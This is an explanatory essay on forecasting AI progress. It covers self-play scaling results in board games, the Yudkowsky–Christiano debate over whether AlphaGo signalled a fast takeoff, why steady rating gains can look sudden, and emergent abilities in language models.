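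4. Train: adjust the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

The last step minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π·log p,

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search.

The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network alone. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 20%. During the 800 simulations, the search finds a strong reply to A, so it tries A only 200 times and B 520 times. B's share of the simulations, 65%, becomes its training target. After training, the network is more likely to give B a higher probability in similar positions, so the next search starts from a better first guess and can find subtler mistakes.

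A developer can therefore use computing power to train the network or to run more simulations per move during play, and both greatly affect how well the program plays. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's final network, playing its preferred move without any search, had a rating of 3055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui (3144). With five seconds of search per move, the same network had a rating of 5185.

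### Past human level in hours

The table shows how long the self-taught programs took to overtake earlier champions. "AlphaGo Lee" is the version that beat Lee Sedol.

| Program and game | Length of full run | Games played in training | Program overtaken | Time to overtake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours |
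| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 4 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | under 2 hours |

Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range. AlphaZero crossed it and overtook Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human, in four hours of training. That short time reflects DeepMind's hardware more than the difficulty of the task. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, so four hours amounted to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years of work for one chip. The four hours also exclude the years DeepMind spent developing the method.

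Accounts differ on whether the learning was smooth. DeepMind's paper says that AlphaGo Zero "progressed smoothly", meaning that its strength did not swing up and down and it did not forget what it had learned. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round of the training loop improved the program slightly. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) instead describes large improvements from small increases in training time, followed by plateaus. Both descriptions fit a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

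AlphaGo Zero's steep rise from beginner to superhuman was short even on a logarithmic scale of training. After three hours, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play took account of territory, influence and which groups of stones would survive. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. If the hardware stayed the same throughout, the rise took about a twelvefold increase in training.

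Human milestones were a poor guide to AlphaGo Zero's progress. Beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

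### Hex on seven board sizes

To see how playing strength depends on the amount of computation used in training, Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. The existing program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play at a rating of zero and measure how far below it each snapshot was.

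For each amount of training, Jones took the best rating that any network had reached. On every board, these best ratings stay flat at the level of random play, then climb by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, then level off at perfect play. If the board has b cells along each side and training takes C arithmetic operations, the rating on the climb is

rating = 510·log₁₀C − 430·b − 4400.

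Random play has a rating of 570 − 270·b. The table uses these two formulas to calculate where the climb starts and ends.

| Board | Rating of random play | Operations before any improvement | Operations for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1320 | 9 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1860 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

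Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones says it multiplies the minimum compute needed for any improvement by four, but the published formulas imply a factor of only about two.

The flat stretch at the start would mislead a forecaster who had results only from the largest board. Below about 4 trillion operations, training on the 9×9 board produces nothing better than random play, and the results don't show that a steady climb is about to begin. Smaller boards show the climb with far less computation, since reaching perfect play on the 5×5 board takes less than a two-thousandth as much as on the 9×9. When Jones fitted the formulas to small boards only, they predicted the curves for larger boards well, and the error shrank rapidly with each board size added.

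This kind of forecast requires small problems that resemble the large one. Braun considered using small Go boards to tune a chess program with little compute, but decided the lessons were unlikely to apply to chess.

Jones had wondered whether strength would jump at some point, as if a network had discovered a key idea. No jump appeared, though Jones warns that this may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. The curve of best ratings is also smoother than the curve of any single network. Each training run follows an S-shaped curve, and a large network starts well below the best rating that a smaller one could reach with the same compute. As the large network catches up, its rating can rise by much more than 500 points per tenfold increase in compute. This may partly explain why AlphaGo Zero improved so much with only twelve times the training.

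Jones also measured the trade-off between using computing power for training and using it for search during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search. With ten times the training, a network needed to search only about four nodes per move to match one that searched 64. Conversely, a developer with a tenth of the computing power for training can reach the same strength by searching about fifteen times as much. A forecaster who tracks only the computing power used for training will therefore underestimate programs that search heavily.

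Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. Jones suggests that they need similar amounts because a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all of them.

### From rating points to a power law

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) show that a straight line in Elo ratings is a power law in disguise. The Elo formula is equivalent to giving each player a positive strength s, such that player 1's expected score against player 2 is

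s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

The rating is the strength on a logarithmic scale:

R = 400·log₁₀ s.

Now suppose that strength grows as computing power C to the power a, so that s = k·C^a for some constant k. Then

R = 400·log₁₀ k + 400·a·log₁₀ C.

Multiplying computing power C by ten adds 1 to log₁₀ C and therefore 400a points to the rating. In Hex the gain is 500 points, so a = 500/400 = 1.25. A player with twice the opponent's computing power has odds of 2^a to 1, which in Hex is 2.38 to 1, or an expected score of 70%.

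Jones compares Hex with a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. The odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' computing power, so a is 1 and a tenfold increase gains 400 points. Jones speculates that a Hex player might similarly have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, with the better strategy winning, but accepts that the resemblance could be a coincidence. The fitted slope for Hex is somewhat steeper than the toy model's.

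| Case | Exponent a | Points per tenfold increase | Points per doubling | Score with twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training compute | 1.25 | 500 | 151 | 70% |
| Toy model | 1 | 400 | 120 | 67% |
| Connect Four and Pentago, network size | 0.88 | 352 | 106 | 65% |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 0.61 | 242 | 73 | 60% |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training compute | 0.55 | 220 | 66 | 59% |

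Thompson, Ge and Manso estimated the slope in the chess row. It is based on computing power during play and includes gains from better software, so its closeness to the figure in the last row is probably a coincidence.

A power law could in principle continue far beyond human level in a game without draws. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that once a chess program is strong enough to beat every human, further gains hardly change its results against people.

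### Connect Four, Pentago and two exceptions

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They repeated every training run six times because luck can make one run better than another. The exponents for the two games were almost identical, even though Pentago offers up to 288 choices per turn and Connect Four at most seven. In Connect Four, the trend with network size held until programs came within about ten rating points of a perfect player.

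The same increase in training compute added less than half as many points in these games as in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why, but they suggest that the games themselves may differ, or that Jones's networks gained more because they grew in depth as well as width. A forecaster who used the Hex slope to predict progress in Connect Four would have expected a hundredfold increase in training compute to add 1,000 points, but the slope measured for Connect Four gives 440.

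The two exponents also determine how large a network should be. If strength grows as size to the power 0.88 and as compute to the power 0.55, the best size grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.63. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large, and training should stop well before it has learned all it can. By this rule, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to 100 times too small, and DeepMind could have reached higher ratings with the same training compute. The rule may not apply to chess and Go, which are far more complex. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, so it can search less in the time allowed for a move.

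The same law failed abruptly in later work. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained programs on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from each other. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, after which larger networks played worse. Different training settings produced stronger Oware players, so the programs had not already reached perfect play. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted that the largest ones would play better.

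Neumann and Gros attribute the reversal to how these games end. As pieces leave the board, many different games reach the same few final positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. The largest Oware network first learned to judge openings and then got worse at it, while its judgement of endings kept improving. A search can easily solve endings anyway, so the improvement there did not make up for the loss on openings. The explanation is incomplete, since removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem. Neumann and Gros also point out that games of Go and chess do not converge on a few final positions in this way.

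Forecasters also need a measure that tracks playing strength. Neumann and Gros found that a network's error in predicting a perfect player's verdicts poorly predicted how its strength would grow. Braun had a similar problem in chess when an automatic rule replaced one network with a larger one that had a lower training error but was about 270 rating points weaker. Braun then switched to test matches.

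The October 2026 paper *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* applies Elo ratings to single-player tasks. It compares the trained programs through simulated two-player contests and fits a straight line to the best ratings at each level of training compute. It uses ratings because a program's average score on a task may not rise smoothly with compute. Some of the regularity in these scaling laws may therefore come from the choice of Elo as the measure.

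### Chess networks that play without search

If training can replace search, a network with enough training should play well without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using evaluations by Stockfish 16 rather than self-play. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, and the networks were trained to predict those 15 billion evaluations. The networks therefore depend on search that Stockfish did before they played any games, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

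The largest network, with 270 million adjustable numbers, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was 2299. They suggest that people resign lost games that the network might have failed to finish, that its occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs, or that the two pools of players are not comparable. The network also had help from the chess program Stockfish, which could choose among its top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. Without this help, the network sometimes played aimlessly and did not finish the game.

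Larger networks played better. In a tournament between programs, a network 30 times larger was rated 274 points higher, or about 185 points for each tenfold increase in size. But search still made a large difference. AlphaZero was rated 1992 there using only its value network and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. For Leela Chess Zero, the figures were 2418 and 2858.

A network's design also affects how well it plays. Ruoss and colleagues say that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which Leela's developers adapted specifically to chess, outperform their own at a similar size and with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network that learned from self-play with search, and says it plays at grandmaster level without search. The network's 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100 is too weak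 a test to confirm that.

*CHSM8* (2026) rates several recent networks that play without search, including DeepMind's, between 2230 and 2580 based on games against Stockfish. It also reports that another chess network, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. A developer can gain those points by using more computation either once, in training, or at every move.

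### Why the curves came after the method

Researchers fitted the curves for Hex, Connect Four, Pentago, checkers and Oware to programs that used AlphaZero's method, which DeepMind had already shown to work. Jones published the Hex curves in 2021, a year after computers first surpassed people on large Hex boards. Developers can use the curves to estimate how much training a known method needs to reach a given strength, but forecasters can't use them to predict when someone will find a method that works.

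Two Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, learned by self-play before 2017, but both remained at a weak amateur level. A forecaster could have measured how they improved with training and used the results to predict the strength of larger versions, but not to predict how much stronger a program could become with a deep network trained to imitate its own search.

Network design mattered almost as much. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Lee's type of network and AlphaGo Zero's on the same set of games. A newer type of layer added more than 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. If extra training compute raised ratings as much in Go as in Hex, gaining 1,200 points through training alone would take about 250 times the compute.

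Once the method is public, repeating it can be cheap. Braun's chess program, which learned from 3.25 million games against itself, cost $43.20 in rented computer time. That figure covers the final training run but not the failed experiments before it. In one of those experiments, Braun left the last part of very long games out of the main training data to keep noisy positions from dominating it. The program then often failed to finish games it was winning.

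The successful run also levelled off. Braun expects more training to add only tens of points, and the program is still about 400 points below the strongest setting of Stockfish 13 on the same scale. Closing that gap would probably require changes to the method, such as a much larger network or deeper search during training, and Braun has not yet shown that any such change works.

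## How steady progress can produce a sudden crossing

People who expect advanced AI to arrive suddenly and people who expect it to arrive gradually both cite AlphaGo as evidence. They agree about most of the match results but disagree about how far AlphaGo was above the earlier trend and whether more general AI systems will progress the same way.

### Whether AlphaGo was a decade early

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that AI could go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui, he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He credited this observation to DeepMind's paper, which says only that people had thought the feat was at least a decade away. Those expectations varied widely. Compared with the long-run trend in Go programs' progress, AlphaGo was 1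 to 2.5 years early when it beat Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky's main argument, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, does not depend on the exact number. He argues that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. Having 19 of the 20 insights that a later system needs does not give an earlier system 95% of the later one's ability. On this view, a forecaster could have tracked the technical ingredients closely and still missed the jump in results.

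Christiano made the opposite case in a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached amateur 4 or 5 dan in 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from extra computing power during play, so the gain was close to the trend. The best humans were only one or two stones stronger than that version, a gap that more computing power could close fairly predictably.

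Yudkowsky suspected that someone had looked back over past progress for a unit that made it seem smooth. He asked how a graph of chess progress would look if it were measured in pawn handicaps, and he thought that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in Go in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant a fixed difference in rating, and that his graph of Go progress dated from before AlphaGo.

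Some of DeepMind's games support Christiano's view of the unit. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and still won 77% of the time. If the handicap counts as 3½ grades and the win rate as another 0.9, AlphaGo was 4.4 grades stronger. The two programs' ratings without a handicap imply a gap of 4.2 grades.

Christiano conceded far more about AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught successor. He first put it five years ahead of the trend, then recalculated. It was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, a gain that would take 16 years at 200 points a year. It arrived after five, which made it 11 years early. He took off at least two years for extra hardware during play, and some more because self-play exaggerates rating differences, but his final guess was still "probably 10 years ahead". At the slower pace of 0.7 stones a year that the handicap games suggest,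 it would be about 15 years early before any deductions. Yudkowsky's figure of a decade was therefore wrong for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol but about right for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published 19 months later.

### Narrow products and large industries

The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress in 2008, thought AlphaGo proved little even if it was a jump. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compared a Go program to a single firm's product, which a small, secretive team can sometimes improve a great deal at once. A nation's economy grows much more steadily because it combines thousands of products. Hanson expected an AI that could do nearly all mental work to develop more like the economy, with many teams contributing small improvements.

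In Christiano's version of this argument, DeepMind could overtake every other Go program by making a serious effort because few people had worked on them. When a technology is valuable, he argued, many companies invest early and build the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky doubted that investors have such foresight. He pointed out that financial markets were only then reacting to the troubles of the Chinese company Evergrande, which he had read about weeks earlier.

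The historical base rate favours the gradualists. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that technologies rarely jump ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and counts around five verified cases. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human ability across most tasks.) AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero was such a jump, but argued that one case among many areas of AI would not change the base rate much.

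Chess also fits Christiano's view better. In 2021, when asked how a graph of chess strength would look, Yudkowsky guessed that it would show a small jump for Deep Blue, a levelling off, and another jump for DeepMind's self-taught programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. Deep Blue was indeed about eight years ahead of home computers. But from 2017 to 2021, as programs with neural networks took over, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by only about 43 points a year.

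The writer Gwern raised a different objection, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that each method improves quickly and then levels off, so a long trend continues only if someone finds the next method in time. Monte Carlo tree search had stalled before AlphaGo, and without neural networks it still does not come close to the best humans. Saying that AlphaGo merely continued the trend therefore leaves out why the trend continued. The objection is strong against treating a trend line as a cause, but weaker against using one to forecast, because Yamashita's line came within a year of the right date even though it didn't specify the next method.

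### From Go to takeoff speeds

Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more powerful AI "takeoff", and they disagree about how fast it will be. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Growth would average about 19% a year for a period before it reached 100%, compared with roughly 3% now. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

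Yudkowsky expects AI to differ from earlier technologies because it can improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 generations, the dying reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size and the growing one has increased 22,000-fold. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so the effect will build up visibly. Chess and Go can't settle this, because the programs that played them did not design their successors. Christiano granted that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved its own play, progress would be extremely fast.

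Later discussions have partly separated "gradual" from "slow". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares AI takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is still too steep to ski down. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. Hanson later said he would also change his mind about AI progress if citations were spread unusually unevenly among research papers.

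Much of this dispute is about what counts as sudden. A program's rating, its results against champions and the public record of those results can change at different speeds. The calculations below illustrate how this happens, using average rates that hide a lot of variation.

### From losing to winning

When a machine's rating rises steadily, the Elo formula predicts an S-shaped rise in its score. The table shows this for a machine that gains 37.6 points a year, the average for chess programs in Thompson and colleagues' data. The last column gives its chance of winning a 25-game match against the champion, assuming no draws.

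| Machine's rating minus the champion's | Years elapsed | Expected score per game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 0 | 9% | under 0.1% |
| −200 | 5 | 24% | 0.2% |
| −100 | 8 | 36% | 7% |
| 0 | 11 | 50% | 50% |
| +100 | 13 | 64% | 93% |
| +200 | 16 | 76% | 99.8% |
| +400 | 21 | 91% | over 99.9% |

The expected score takes 21 years to rise from 9% to 91%, but the chance of winning the match rises from 7% to 93% in just over five years. Someone who followed only match results would see no change for decades and then a fairly abrupt one, even though the rating rose at the same rate throughout. At the average pace for Go programs, 84 points a year, the rise in expected score takes about ten years and the rise in the chance of winning the match takes a little over two.

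Chess players could foresee the crossing because programs and champions had ratings on nearly the same scale. It was harder to foresee in Go, where nobody agreed exactly how a program's online rank compared with a professional grade.

The choice of scale also affects how the rise looks. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) plots chess progress in Elo ratings, which gives a roughly straight line rising 50 points a year. It also plots the same progress on an exponential version of the scale, which gives an upward curve. If strength means the odds of beating a fixed opponent, gaining 50 points a year doubles strength every 2.4 years.

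Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's position with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it, and when its IQ goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but without the right measure, nobody would know how close the jump to 200 was.

### A jump in spending

A company can also buy many years of progress at once. On the chess trend of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a machine with 1,000 times the power of its rivals gains

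242 × log₁₀(1,000) = 726 points,

or about 19 years of progress at 37.6 points a year. If the best machine was 363 points below the champion, the new one is 363 above, and the expected score goes from 11% to 89% with no machines in between.

If hardware accounts for half of that slope and better software for the other half, the machine gains 363 points. That is still nearly ten years of progress, but it is only enough to match the champion.

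In chess, outsiders could see such a jump coming because Hsu and colleagues published their plan for Deep Thought's successor in 1990. In Go, outsiders could see that the leading programs ran on modest machines, which left room for a jump, but they couldn't see how much DeepMind was spending. Extra hardware accounted for between a third and four fifths of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, depending on the baseline.

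The room for such jumps shrinks as an industry grows. If the largest project in a field costs $1 million, a company can spend 1,000 times as much for $1 billion. If the largest already costs $1 billion, the same multiple costs $1 trillion. This arithmetic is the best support for Christiano's claim that a funding gap like the one in Go is unlikely in a large industry. He estimates that even the Manhattan Project, which he considers close to the extreme case, took only a couple of percent of total munitions spending. But the arithmetic does not limit how much a new idea can improve performance at the same cost.

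### A new method

Suppose a program is 800 points below the champion and gains 20 points a year. A forecaster extends this trend and predicts a crossing in 40 years. Five years later the gap is 700 points, and the predicted crossing is still 35 years away. Someone then publishes a method that gains 200 points a year, Christiano's figure for Go. The program catches up in three and a half years, a tenth of the time the forecaster expected.

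A forecaster can't predict the change from the line, because every earlier rating fits the slow rate perfectly, and can only react quickly once the new method appears. Two years after the change, the program has gained 400 points instead of 40, and a forecast based on those two years alone would be exactly right. A forecast that averages all seven years, with a gain of 71 points a year, would put the crossing more than four years away instead of one and a half.

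Computer chess mostly avoided this problem because programs kept the same basic search from the 1970s to Deep Blue, and neural networks arrived after programs had passed human level. Go programs changed method twice. Programmers published the first new method, Monte Carlo tree search, in 2006, about ten years before the crossing, so forecasters had time to measure the new rate of progress. Yamashita made his accurate forecast in 2011, after that change. The second change was to neural networks. Networks that predict moves became public ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, but the value network became public only with AlphaGo's results, too late for a useful forecast.

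### Few public tests

If a program gains 84 Elo points a year and plays a champion every year, its expected score can rise from 44% to 56% from one match to the next as it overtakes the champion. If it plays only every six years, it gains 504 points between matches, and its expected score can rise from 19% to 81%. The second record looks like a leap, even though the program improved at the same rate.

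The public record for Go is limited. The graph on computer-go.info includes only public, full-board games against a human with a known rating and at a known handicap, so it excludes anything a company tested privately. The next table gives the ratings that Silver and colleagues later published for three versions of AlphaGo playing at five seconds per move. The TPUs listed in it are Google's specialised AI chips.

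| Version | Public result | Rating | Chips during play | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3144 | 176 graphics chips | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3739 | 48 TPUs | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | won 60 online games, January 2017 | 4858 | 4 TPUs | 112 |

Between these dates AlphaGo improved at a nearly constant average rate. It gained the last 1,119 points while playing on a twelfth as many TPUs, so more hardware during play cannot explain that gain. Brundage estimates Lee's rating at about 3500, which is 239 points below AlphaGo Lee's. That gap implies a score of 80% for AlphaGo Lee, which matches its 4–1 win. At 115 points a month, a program would go from 400 points below Lee to 400 above in seven months. At the average rate of improvement in chess, the same climb took two decades. AlphaGo's ratings come mostly from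 games between programs, so its true rate of improvement was probably lower.

More frequent testing would therefore have made AlphaGo's rise look smoother but not slow. It would have helped most before October 2015, when DeepMind already had private results. An early version with a policy network and no value network might have ranked halfway between Crazy Stone and the finished program, as the stripped-down version in DeepMind's tests did. DeepMind has not published when it built each part, so outsiders can't tell whether its staff saw a jump.

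Short matches add to the confusion. After Lee's second loss, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, about how AlphaGo seemed to play even games and then won them. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note that the way AlphaGo lost had at least partly invalidated the essay.

Chess had much better coverage, because programs played in rated events for decades, though the strongest machines played the fewest games.

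### The last few stones

The range from beginner to professional 9 dan is 38 stones, and amateur 5 dan, where Zen stood in 2012, is only four stones from the top. A program that gains one stone a year needs 38 years to cross the human range but only four to cross the last part, which includes every professional. AI Impacts notes that the top Go ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones. Chess is similar but less extreme. The grandmaster title is 382 points below Carlsen's record, or 18% of the range. A program gaining 37.6 points a year would cover that gap in about ten years.

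This is why the same history can look either sudden or gradual. Programs failed against professionals for decades and then won within two years, but their rise through the whole range of human players took more than 30 years. Forecasters in both games could have measured the distance to the top in advance, but in Go they could not be sure that gaining a stone at the top would take the same amount of progress as gaining one lower down. If each of the last four stones took twice as much progress, the four years would become eight.

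Yudkowsky has made a broader version of this argument about intelligence. He says the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, though people imagine it as large. AI might therefore take decades to reach the level of an ordinary person and then pass Einstein almost at once. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Alexander writes that he found this convincing, partly because of Go, until he saw Grace's evidence that machines usually take decades to go from mediocre to excellent human performance.

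Grace's own explanation is that people differ partly because of harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, however hard the machine was to design, so small biological differences between people may correspond to large differences in engineering effort. Alexander also suggests that human brains are so poorly suited to chess that the worst players are close to the worst possible. AI Impacts found that programs reached beginner level about as soon as they could play a full game, which supports this. Much of the range in chess and Go also reflects years of practice, so it is weak evidence of how far apart two people's brains are.

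In other tasks, machines have crossed the human range at different speeds. AI Impacts (2020) found that they took over 30 years to cross it in draughts and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft. Image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. For Atari games, Brundage thought programs were near human level only around 2014 and 2015, and suspected that humans occupy a "fairly small band" of possible skill.

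How long a program takes to cross the human range depends on the width of the range and the speed of progress, and speed varies far more. Chess programs took 49 years to gain the 2,100 rating points between a beginner and the best human. At the rate AlphaGo improved between its public matches, a program would gain that many points in 18 months.

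## Predicting new abilities in language models

Chess forecasters could compare a program's rating with the champion's while computers got steadily faster. People now most want to forecast language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. After learning to predict text, a single model can write software, answer medical questions or prove theorems. No one opponent or score covers all these tasks, so a forecaster has to look for a common scale, a steadily growing input and a human level to compare with.

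For language models, the input is harder to define than the speed of a chess computer. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it succeeds at a task. They can also let the finished model write out its reasoning at length before it answers, much as they can let a chess program search longer. Developers can put computing power into any of these three, and the data matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient, gains that a forecast based only on the number of chips would have missed.

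### What pretraining loss measures

The nearest thing to a steady curve is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came i-th, then

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 60% has a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the first model has a perplexity of 2.

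Loss falls smoothly as training grows, much as ratings rose in the Hex experiments. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

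Loss is much less useful for predicting a particular ability, because it averages over everything in the text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 10% to giving them 90%. The model has more or less learned to multiply, but its loss has fallen by only ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002. Loss can also rise without the model losing any important ability. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and would therefore have infinite perplexity.

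Loss also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Even a perfect forecast of loss would therefore not have been enough to predict what the models could do.

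### Abilities that seemed to appear from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if only the larger models had it and nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 failed almost completely at three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters. If many abilities arrived like this, forecasters would get no warning from the trend in smaller models' results.

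*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, attributed the reported jumps in ability to scoring. Most came from tests that gave no credit for a partly correct answer. On such a test, a model that gets two digits of a sum right and one wrong scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for each correct digit, the jump in arithmetic scores became a fairly smooth climb. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

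The reply explains many of the jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models trained on the same data. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when measured with smooth scores. This value differs between tasks, and researchers learn it only after a model has passed it.

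Later work suggests that smooth curves are less common than the reply might suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Small changes in the experiment could change the shape of the curve. Luck in training also matters. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run either learned the skill or didn't, and larger models had a better chance of learning it. A developer who trains one model of each size would see a sudden jump in ability.

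### Ten steps in a row

Simple arithmetic shows how all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance, p, of success at each step. It then completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table also shows how many steps in a row the model could complete half the time.

| Success at each step | Success at ten steps | Steps it completes half the time |
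|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 70% | 3% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 11% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 35% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 60% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |

As a model's success rate per step rises from 70% to 95%, it goes from almost always failing a ten-step task to completing it more often than not. At 70%, there is about a one-in-four chance that it fails all 50 tasks in a 50-task test, and the tester may then report that it lacks the ability.

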